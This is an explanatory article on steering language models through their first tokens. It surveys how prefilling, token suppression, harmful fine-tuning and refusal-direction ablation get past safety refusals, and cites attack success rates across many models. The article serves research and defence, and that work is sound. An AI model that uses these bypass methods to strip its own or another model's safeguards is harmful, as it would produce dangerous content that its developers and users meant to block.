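# Steering language models through their first tokens: forcing and suppressing the openings of refusals and reasoning

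## How a model's opening can be forced or suppressed

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each one on all the text before it, including their own earlier output. The first few tokens of a reply, its opening, therefore influence everything that follows. A reply that starts with "I cannot" tends to continue as a refusal, and one that starts with a line of arithmetic tends to continue with more calculation.

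The software that runs a model can force the first tokens of a response or block some of them. Developers use this to get output in a set format or to turn a model's reasoning on and off. Attackers use it to get past refusals, and safety researchers use it to see how a model behaves after an opening it would rarely produce on its own. How much control this gives them depends on how strongly the opening affects the rest of the response.

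### Next-token prediction

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token with logit z gets the probability e^z divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

For a prompt x and a reply y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product of conditional probabilities:

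P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum with one term per token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used that sum in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* to track what training changes at each position of a reply.

The first factor depends only on the prompt, and every later factor also depends on y₁. Forcing works because the model computes the second distribution from the text so far, so the result is the same whether the model sampled y₁ or a person typed it in.

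### The chat template and the thinking block

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's library for running language models, explains that a template joins the messages and adds control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. For many models, the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the tokens that come next form the opening of the reply. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

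Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, need another pair of markers around the thinking block. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) shows a typical layout: system instructions, the user's message, the start of the assistant's turn, the thinking block between its two markers, and then the answer. A developer can therefore set two openings, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Hugging Face notes that if the developer writes the start of the answer, the template closes the thinking block first, so the model can no longer reason inside it. The block stays open if the developer writes the start of the reasoning instead.

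A developer can also force the markers that open and close a model's thinking. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained its models partly on replies with an empty thinking block, so inserting an empty block at the start of the assistant's turn prevents the model from thinking. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the prompts with thinking on and off and finds that they differ only in the empty block and some trailing white space. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek recommended forcing every output of its R1 models to begin with the opening marker and a line break, because the models sometimes wrote an empty block on their own, which could hurt their performance.

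### Forcing, prefilling and suppression

Forcing a token means giving it probability 1 and every other token probability 0. Prefilling forces a run of tokens. Someone writes the start of the model's turn, s, and the model continues from there. The continuation is a sample from P(· | x, s), the model's ordinary distribution given the prompt x and the start s. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* illustrated this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a question about its favourite colour. The developer supplies a reply that breaks off at "it would be green because", and the model continues with a reason for choosing green. More practically, developers can start the reply with the first characters of a data format so that the model skips its preamble. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in models, also lets its auditing program use prefilling.

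Suppression removes a token from the options, and the model chooses among the rest. The software sets the token's logit to minus infinity, so softmax gives it probability zero. If the token had probability p before, every other token's probability is multiplied by 1 / (1 − p), which keeps their relative proportions the same.

Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" 90% of the time, with "Unfortunately" 6% and with "The" 4%. Suppressing "I" raises "Unfortunately" to 60% and "The" to 40%, so suppressing one refusal opening may lead to another refusal in different words. Forcing "The" makes every reply start with "The".

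Adding a bias to a token's logit before sampling can either force or suppress that token. OpenAI lets developers do this on some of its models, with biases between −100 and 100. With otherwise standard settings, a bias of b multiplies the token's odds against any other token by e^b, so a bias of 5 multiplies them by about 148. A bias of −100 bans the token for most purposes, and a bias of 100 makes the model choose it over all others.

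Banning one token can redirect a whole text. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page shows this with the prompt "Once upon a". With "time" banned, both with and without a leading space, the model continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from Edgar Allan Poe. Other bans change very little. In the page's recipe example, the model may write "saucepan" when "pot" is banned. In the current version, OpenAI also warns that a banned word can return with different capitalization or as a sequence of other tokens. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* shows that a bias of −10 on a surname has no effect until the developer applies it to the token that includes the space before the name.

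The same library has one function that suppresses tokens throughout a text and another that suppresses them only at the beginning. It can also suppress the token that ends a text until the output reaches a minimum length. In Hugging Face's example, a model completes "A number:" with "one" and stops, but when a minimum length prevents it from stopping there, it writes "one thousand".

### A worked example

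Consider one harmful request, which a tester sends to model A many times. The model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and with compliance 2% of the time. After the refusal opening, harmful text follows in 1% of cases. After the compliant opening, it follows in 90%. The overall rate of harm is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0278, or about 2.8%.

Model B also opens with a refusal in 98% of cases and complies in the other 2%. Harm again follows 1% of the refusal openings, but only 10% of the compliant ones. Its overall rate of harm is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0118, or about 1.2%.

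| Condition | Harm, model A | Harm, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Refusal opening forced | 1% | 1% |
| Compliant opening forced | 90% | 10% |

Ordinary testing barely distinguishes A from B. The benchmark that Qi and colleagues use has 330 requests. If all of them behaved like this one, A would be expected to give about nine harmful replies and B about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the compliant opening forced, A would be expected to give 297 and B 33.

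The 98% is plausible. On that benchmark, Qi and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Rare openings are also a problem for training, because a model that hardly ever starts a harmful reply is hardly ever penalized for how it would have continued. This is part of their explanation for *shallow safety alignment*, safety training that changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens.

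Suppressing the refusal has the same effect as forcing compliance when a model has only two possible openings, but real models have more. Suppose model A opens with its stock refusal 98% of the time, a differently worded refusal 1% of the time and compliance 1% of the time. Suppressing the stock refusal raises the other two to 50% each, so the rate of harm is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.90, or about 46%. This is much higher than in ordinary use and about half the rate under forcing.

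### Measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under an attack. For model A with the compliant opening forced, it is 90%. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests with an attack and otherwise speak of a harmfulness rate, whereas *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) uses it for any compliance with a harmful prompt.

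*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request. It has to be reported alongside the attack success rate, because forcing the refusal opening on every request would lower that rate to 1% for model A but make the model useless.

*KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens, it is the sum, over all tokens v, of P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)). It is zero when the two are identical. Researchers can compute it at each position of a reply to see where two models differ. Models A and B have the same distribution over openings, so their divergence there is zero. If one counts only whether the continuation after the compliant opening is harmful, A's split is 90 to 10 and B's is 10 to 90, which gives a divergence of about 1.76 (with natural logarithms).

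A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect some property, such as an eventual refusal, from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its next token. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Openings as causes and openings as signs

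A refusal opening is nearly always followed by a refusal, which could have two explanations. The opening may cause the refusal, so the model would have complied after a different start. Or the model's processing of the prompt may already have determined the refusal, in which case the opening only reflects it and the model would still refuse a sentence after a different start.

Model A fits the first account, because changing its opening raises its rate of harmful replies from 1% to 90%. Model B is closer to the second. Both models' usual replies almost always open with a refusal and continue with harmless text, so an observer who saw only those replies would have little basis for telling the models apart.

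For a single prompt, a forced opening leads to the same distribution over continuations as the same opening sampled freely. This doesn't necessarily hold for averages over many prompts. Suppose a model opens compliantly on two requests out of a hundred because those two are borderline, and always refuses the other ninety-eight. A researcher can't infer from the two compliant responses how the model would continue after a compliant opening on the other requests, and has to force the opening on them to find out.

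The first token can be an extremely good sign of whether a model will refuse. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measures a model's tendency to refuse by comparing the logits of typical refusal openers with those of typical compliant ones. For one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 recorded refusals began with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". The paper still treats this score as a proxy and uses full replies to judge behaviour separately, which is sensible because changing the score may not change the behaviour. A reply's opening also doesn't always match its outcome. The annotation guide in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) allows for replies that start compliantly and decline later, with a phrase such as "However, I cannot", and it requires annotators to record the opening and the outcome separately.

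Sometimes a model's activations signal a coming refusal when its text does not. Ri and colleagues fitted a probe to the activations at the first token of the thinking block, and it predicted well whether the final answer would be a refusal. The word at that position was of little or no use for predicting this. Neither finding shows what replacing the word would do.

A successful probe is also weaker evidence of a settled decision than it looks. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied models that discuss several candidate answers before naming one. They placed probes one token before the name of a wrong candidate. In the small model Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the name about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The probe was at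 chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote its final answer in the conclusion, and reached 85.7% one token before. A probe placed just before "I cannot" might likewise detect only the next words.

This does not always hold. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with its thinking block on, Han and colleagues could read its final answer much better than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues cannot tell what reversed the result.

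A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the text it is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must either act or abstain, reports that probes did little better than a text-only baseline through three quarters of the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, but reached 0.976 at the end. By then the activations may contain only what the model has just written, so a probe at that point is poor evidence about earlier points in the reasoning.

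To show that something causes a model's behaviour, an experimenter has to change it. Forcing and suppression change the text, while *steering* changes the activations by pushing them in a chosen direction as the model runs. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) first used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. They then steered along the direction associated with that decision, which flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. At the upper end, the direction clearly has a strong influence on the decision. At 7%, the probe may mostly be detecting a decision that steering does little to change.

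## Safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens

In June 2024 Qi and colleagues argued that shallow safety alignment is a shortcut in which training teaches a model to open with a refusal but leaves unchanged most of what it would write after any other opening. They tested the idea on two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Both companies had released a *base model*, trained only to predict text, and a chat version with added safety training, so comparing the two shows what the training changed.

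The idea had forerunners. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that turning a base model into an assistant mostly changes the format of its replies. Lin and colleagues found that the differences between base and tuned models fade as a reply gets longer, and Zhang and Wu found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) shifts topic and style mainly at the start of a text. Zhao and colleagues had already used a similar effect to attack models. Qi and colleagues applied the idea to safety and used it as a single explanation for several known attacks.

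### The evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

Both chat models refused in stock phrases. Gemma began 96.7% of its replies to the benchmark's 330 harmful requests with "I am unable", and Llama's replies usually began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". This alone is weak evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, since a model with thorough safety training could also refuse in stock phrases. Qi and colleagues therefore tested how much refusal openings affect models without safety training. They forced the base models to start their replies with these openings, let them continue, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

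| Forced opening | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With nothing forced, the chat versions gave harmful replies to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. A model with no safety training is therefore about as harmless as one that has it when its reply starts with the right five or six words. The base models were trained on enough text to continue a refusal as a refusal. "I apologize" works less well, presumably because many things can follow an apology, including an answer to the request.

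The experiment doesn't test how a model chooses when to refuse. A base model forced to start every reply with this opening would refuse requests for recipes too, so real safety training has to make the opening depend on the request. Once it does, the model needs very little further change to keep the rest of the reply harmless, and there is no obvious reason why rewarding harmless replies would change it more than that.

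To test whether training had stopped there, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 requests with harmful answers generated by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. At each position, they gave the base and chat models the request and the harmful answer up to that point, then computed the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Soon after the start of a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of the base model, which would continue the answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

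If the later predictions are so similar, a chat model that gets past the first few tokens without refusing should behave much like a base model. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the beginnings of the same harmful answers. The share of harmful replies from Llama's chat version rose from almost zero to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. About three quarters of the rise came from the first five tokens.

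The curve flattens below 60%. Some of the remainder may reflect safety training that survived, but part of it is probably bad answers rather than refusals. The base model reached only 68.6% on these requests without any prefilling, and the judge counted only replies with the highest of five harm scores.

Later tests found the same weakness elsewhere, but its severity varied widely between models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, prefilled harmful text for 100 requests and again found that longer prefills succeeded more often. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, used six prefilled tokens in their main tests. On one benchmark, a judge model classified 27.1% of Llama 2 7B's replies as harmful, compared with more than 90% for Mistral 7B and both sizes of Vicuna. They also varied the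 number of prefilled tokens and found that safety training gave Vicuna-13B no useful protection compared with a version that lacked it.

Their results also show that the success rate depends heavily on how it is measured. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 73.1% using a rule that looks for refusal phrases and 22.9% using the judge model. The two methods use different thresholds, and a reply can avoid every stock refusal phrase without being much help.

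### Why training stops at the opening

In supervised fine-tuning, models learn to imitate replies that people wrote. When people are asked to write a good reply to a harmful request, they refuse from the first word. Nobody naturally writes two steps of a dangerous recipe and then declines to continue, so the training data contain no examples of stopping halfway.

Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model has generated itself, so the shortage gets worse as training makes compliant openings rarer. Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts. Then 100,000 samples include about ten replies in which training could penalize the harmful continuation. If those penalties make compliant openings ten times rarer, the next 100,000 samples include about one.

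Qi and colleagues give an extreme case. Let h be a harmful answer to request x, with first token h₁ and remaining tokens h₍>₁₎. Training could produce a model with

P(h₁ | x) = 0 and P(h₍>₁₎ | x, h₁) = 1.

The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, yet anyone who forces h₁ gets the rest with certainty. No real model is this extreme, but a training objective that depends only on whole replies gives this model the same score as one that would refuse at every position.

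Another reason is that, in the refusals training does include, the first few tokens make the rest easy to predict. At each position, supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. The gradient of this loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a reply, the gradient is −0.95, which produces a large update. After "I cannot fulfill your", the model might give "request" a probability of 0.98. The gradient is then −0.02, so the update is small.

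Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem to this effect in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that after some position, the base model gives each next token of a refusal or a harmful answer a probability above 1 − ε. The later positions then contribute terms of order √ε to the gradient, and any fixed number of sufficiently small training steps leaves the distributions at those positions close to the base model's. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

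The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions for both kinds of reply, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5, the gradient in the example above is −0.5, which is not negligible, and a refusal can have hundreds of later tokens. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. The theorem gives a good reason to expect training to favour the opening, but it doesn't predict by how much.

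Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, arguing that ordinary fine-tuning spreads its corrections across the whole reply and gives the opening too little weight. On 500 harmful examples, they compared the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B with the same model with a safety instruction in its prompt. The divergence between the two peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after the thirtieth. Fine-tuning the model on its own refusals only partly closed this gap, both in the opening and later.

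Although the copy had the same parameters as the original, its predictions still differed mainly at the start. So safety training isn't the only thing that can concentrate KL divergence in the opening. Refusing and complying call for different words at the start of a reply, so any change that makes a model refuse more is likely to show up there first.

Preference data may add to the effect. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025; a different Qi) shortened the replies in preference datasets and used them to train reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning. One reward model picked the better reply in 75.85% of test cases when trained on full replies, 76.35% when trained on only the first 40% of each reply, and 69.92% when trained on the first quarter. If the beginning is enough to tell which reply people preferred, the end adds little to training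 on those preferences. However, the data concerned general helpfulness as well as safety, and 40% of a reply is much more than a few tokens.

### How quickly fine-tuning undoes it

Developers often fine-tune chat models, and a small amount of harmful data at this stage can remove a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the attack success rate during training. It rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six, or three to four passes over the examples.

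The loss at each position explains the speed. Safety training had given the first tokens of harmful answers a very low probability in the chat model, so the loss there was high and the gradients were large. Later tokens already had fairly high probabilities, so they produced smaller gradients. Qi and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original was again largest over the first few tokens.

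This is still a correlation between where the model changed and how it behaved. A better test is to prevent the early change and see whether the model stays safe. Qi and colleagues did this with a training objective that kept the first five tokens close to their original distribution. Harmful fine-tuning then produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for standard fine-tuning.

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, separated the two parts of the process in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by forcing each kind of opening. The original model gave harmful answers in 3.67% of cases after a refusal opening and in 87% after other openings. These rates are close to the 1% and 90% of the imaginary model A in the previous section.

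They then fine-tuned it in several ways. Two kinds of harmless training data, both of which made the model agree to requests more readily, raised the overall rate of harm from 8.7% to 56% and 73%. When they forced a refusal opening, the rates fell to 3% and 5%. This kind of fine-tuning had changed little besides the opening, as the shortcut account predicts.

Openly harmful data had a larger effect. After training on up to 5,000 such examples, the model gave harmful answers 78% of the time even when its reply began with a refusal. Kazdan and colleagues also found that harmless-looking data could have a similar effect while leaving refusal openings almost as common as before. Fine-tuning therefore does its damage fastest in the first few tokens, but with more or different data the damage extends well beyond them.

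### Whether safety ends with the opening

A model can still be safe beyond the first few tokens even if safety training mostly changed those tokens. A small KL divergence later in the response can matter if it affects the right token. Comparing the base and trained models also doesn't show what the base model could already do, such as recognize dangerous text, which it might have learned from its pretraining data.

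Bach and colleagues partly tested this. At each step of a reply, they lowered the logits of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap. This exaggerates whatever difference training has made. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while scores on most ordinary benchmarks moved by a point or two. The differences that remained after the opening therefore pointed in a safe direction but were too weak. However, a model given four prefilled tokens resumes at the fifth, where training still has some effect, so the result may not hold a hundred tokens in.

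Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefills, using up to thousands of tokens of a harmful answer and checking whether the model refused within the next fifty. On one benchmark, 25 prefilled tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% with 100 tokens.

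Then they interrupted the harmful text with the control tokens that open an assistant's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The model could evidently still detect that the text was harmful, but it mostly didn't act on this until a new turn began.

That result fits the original diagnosis fairly well if the diagnosis is read as a claim about *when* models refuse. The inserted tokens put the model back in the position where safety training has had most of its effect. The experiment does rule out the stronger claim that nothing relevant to safety remains after the opening. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, makes a similar distinction for alignment training in general. It says the evidence fits the shallow account "in selected models and settings" but doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

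A long, proper refusal doesn't guarantee a safe ending either. Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at random points, often after a long safe opening, then added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it produced harmful text in more than 75% of cases, and ten added tokens could be enough. Prefilling a harmful opening is the special case of this attack in which the refusal is cut off before its first word.

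Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth is the wrong thing to measure, since models tend to continue whatever they were just writing. This seems right when an attacker can edit the reply at any point. It matters less when someone controls only the beginning, because a model that starts a refusal on its own nearly always finishes it, judging by the 3.67% in Kazdan and colleagues' test.

The phrase "the first few tokens" is also imprecise about how many tokens matter. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports an experiment on models' internal activations. Repairing the signal of harm at the first token alone recovered only 9% of the lost refusals, while repairing it over the first half of the response worked as well as repairing it throughout.

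### Newer models

Developers have known about the problem since 2024, but models newer than Llama 2 and the first Gemma still have it. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 newer open-weight models, from families such as Llama 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, on 179 plainly harmful requests and found every model vulnerable. For nearly all of the large recent models, some prefill worked on close to 100% of the requests. For the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, the figure was 75%. Larger models within a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

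These figures assume an attacker who makes 115 attempts per request and needs only one to work. The comparison without prefilling allowed the same number of attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful reply to 83% of the requests, so its problem isn't confined to forced openings. Kimi-K2-Thinking had one of the highest refusal rates in ordinary use, but a single type of prefill, tried in five variants, succeeded on over 90% of requests. This matches the pattern Qi and colleagues described more than a year before the model was released.

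Even so, models have become better at resisting the simplest compliant openings. Across six recent models, openings that only expressed a general willingness to help succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests. Openings that also restated the request reached 47.1%, and more elaborate ones did better still. A few agreeable words should have been enough if safety in these models ended after a few tokens. Getting them to comply now seems to require a prefill that does more to establish what the rest of the reply will be.

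When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the thinking block of reasoning models, several models wrote harmful text there and then refused in the answer. The researchers reasonably counted this as a successful attack, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. But these models did recover from a bad opening, though late, which the original account would not lead one to expect. The resistance of gpt-oss-120b depended on being able to reason about the request first. Prefilled reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, while prefills elsewhere in the output succeeded on at least 99%.

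There is less evidence on the large companies' closed models. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models decline to continue misconduct that someone has written into their earlier output. GPT-5.2 declined about 94% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92%, compared with about 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the rate better than size did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger than Claude 4.5 Haiku, declined only about 76% of the time. These rates can't be compared with the attack success rates above, because continuing misconduct isn't the same as answering a harmful request. They do suggest that training can weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever came before.

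Some recent methods train models to reason about safety before they answer, and their KL curves look different. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout the output on safety data and low on general data. The high divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, but not that it made them safer, because a new style of reasoning would raise the measure just as much.

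*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation, commits to a decision in one token, and then replies. The versions with and without safety training diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision token, and the difference fades during the reply. According to the paper, this removes the single point of attack that a refusal opening creates. Yet overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe. The training made the reply somewhat harder to corrupt, but its safety still depends a good deal on one token, which now comes at the end of the assessment instead of at the start of the output.

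## What a forced opening does inside the model

A model that complies after a forced opening may have stopped recognizing that the request is harmful, or it may still recognize the harm and comply anyway. Its replies alone aren't enough to tell which. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon read the activations of small open-weight models, then altered them to find which ones affect refusal. Most of the experiments used the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a few checks used models with up to 14 billion.

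One short compliant opening cut the main model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. After the same opening, three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters refused at most 5% of requests. Two larger models refused somewhat more, 15% for Phi-3-medium and 24% for Qwen2.5-7B. The main model did answer the requests. In a sample of 50 of its replies, 48 weren't refusals, and 45 of those were harmful.

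### The request still registers as harmful

Kwon trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt, and it reached an AUROC of 0.996. Its score averaged 0.975 out of 1 on the harmful requests that the model answered after the forced opening, and 0.055 on harmless requests.

The forced opening couldn't have changed these scores, because in models of this kind the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The forced tokens come after the prompt, so the activations over the prompt are the same with or without them. As Kwon acknowledges, the informative part of the result is that the model had a strong signal of harm on the requests it went on to answer.

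That signal still seems to push towards refusal. After a milder opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The probe's score predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer the probe read. The length of the prompt and the number of alarming words in it barely predicted refusal. Seventy requests is a small sample, but the result is consistent with a strong enough opening outweighing the harm signal.

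Two results suggest that the probe detects harm rather than a coming refusal, which are hard to tell apart in Qwen2.5-1.5B because it normally refuses every harmful request in the set. The small model SmolLM2 refused only 63% of harmful requests without a forced opening, yet its probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.990. When Kwon gave Qwen harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), the model refused 59% of them, although their average harm score was only 0.23.

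### An early stretch of the reply decides

Kwon used *activation patching* to see which activations matter. This means changing the activations at chosen positions while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

In the first version of the experiment, Kwon replaced all the activations in one layer at the start of the reply with their average over harmful prompts, and refusals returned to 100%. Using the average over harmless prompts also returned refusals to 100%, so the first result did not prove that the missing harm signal was the problem. Any large enough disruption interrupts the compliant text, and the model then defaults to refusing.

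A narrower version added only the *harm direction*, a vector d that points from the typical activations on harmless prompts towards those on harmful ones. This changes the activations from h to h + αd, where α sets the strength. Adding the vector throughout the reply raised refusals to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random vectors of the same size, though the best of these reached 60%. It also caused refusals on 12% of harmless requests with the same opening. The effect is real but only partly specific to harm.

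Kwon then varied where in the reply the harm direction went in.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Onset of the reply only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole reply | 41% |
| Whole reply, at half strength | 0% |

The first token alone does not seem to decide whether the model refuses, because repairing the onset recovered very little, much less than repairing the whole reply. In a follow-up test, repairing the first third of the reply was enough.

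The replies in this test were only 22 tokens long, including the forced ones, so the first half was the forced opening and about seven tokens after it. The result therefore means that roughly the first ten tokens decide the outcome, not just the first one, which is still close to what Qi and colleagues meant by shallow alignment. A change in the second half also had only about eleven tokens to produce a visible refusal, so the test may understate what a late repair could do in a longer reply.

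Restoring refusals required adding the harm direction to the forced tokens. When Kwon added it only to the tokens the model had generated, refusals stayed at 3% or less. The opening's wording also mattered. With the forced tokens included, the repair brought refusals back to 86% after a one-word opening, but to 12% at best after a longer one that promised detailed help.

### Transplanting a refusal

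The reverse experiment inserted the model's state from a refusal into a reply that would otherwise comply. Kwon averaged the activations over the early part of the reply separately for normal replies, in which the model refused, and for replies in which the forced opening made it comply. The difference between these averages is a vector that should move the model from complying to refusing.

Kwon computed the vector from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. Adding it over the first half of the reply raised refusals from about zero to 74%. Refusals reached 78% when it was added over the whole reply, but only 13% when it was added at the onset alone. A random vector of the same size had no effect. On harmless requests, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

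This effect is much stronger than that of the harm direction, and it occurs in the same early stretch. However, the vector contains everything that differs between writing a refusal and writing an answer, including traces of the words themselves. It might work by making the model's activations look as if it had already begun to refuse, so that the model continues the refusal much as it had continued the compliant opening. The experiment shows that changing the early activations is enough to reverse the outcome, but it doesn't isolate a decision to refuse within them.

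### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safeguard

A forced opening could work by switching off something that safety training put in place, or the model could simply be continuing the text, as language models do. Kwon tried to separate these possibilities with *attention knockout*. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one, and a knockout blocks chosen links between tokens.

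When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the forced tokens, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Both figures stayed close to their original values when Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or stopped later parts of the reply from attending to the forced tokens. The intervention can't affect the first token after the opening, because the model computes that token's probabilities at the last forced token. The experiment therefore tests only how the opening keeps its influence after that first token.

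The same test on the base model is the most informative, because a base model has no safeguard for a forced opening to disable. The knockout cut its rate of harmful replies from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the rate fell from 68% to 30% with the knockout and to 66% with the control. The dependence on the opening evidently exists before any safety training, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that base models also continue a forced refusal.

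Safety training seems to change what happens when the knockout weakens the opening's influence. The knockout lowers the probability of the compliant continuation and raises that of other tokens. In the chat model, the increase for refusal tokens equalled 24% of the compliant continuation's loss, compared with 3% in the base model.

The base-model result shows that ordinary continuation is enough to make a model depend on the opening, but active suppression could also play a part in a chat model. The knockout restored refusal in only about a quarter of cases, so most of the opening's influence must come through other pathways. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the knockout removed the harmful instructions without increasing refusals.

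Another test changed the output of the model's feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. The change restored refusals to 47% in the chat model and at first seemed to reveal a mechanism specific to safety training. A stricter version, which passed on only the part of the change that came from attention to the forced tokens, showed no such mechanism in the feed-forward parts.

### Refusal as a single direction

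In the influential paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made refusal look much simpler. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful instructions at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then kept the vector that controlled refusal best.

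With r as that vector scaled to length 1, they removed it from the activations h at every layer and token:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

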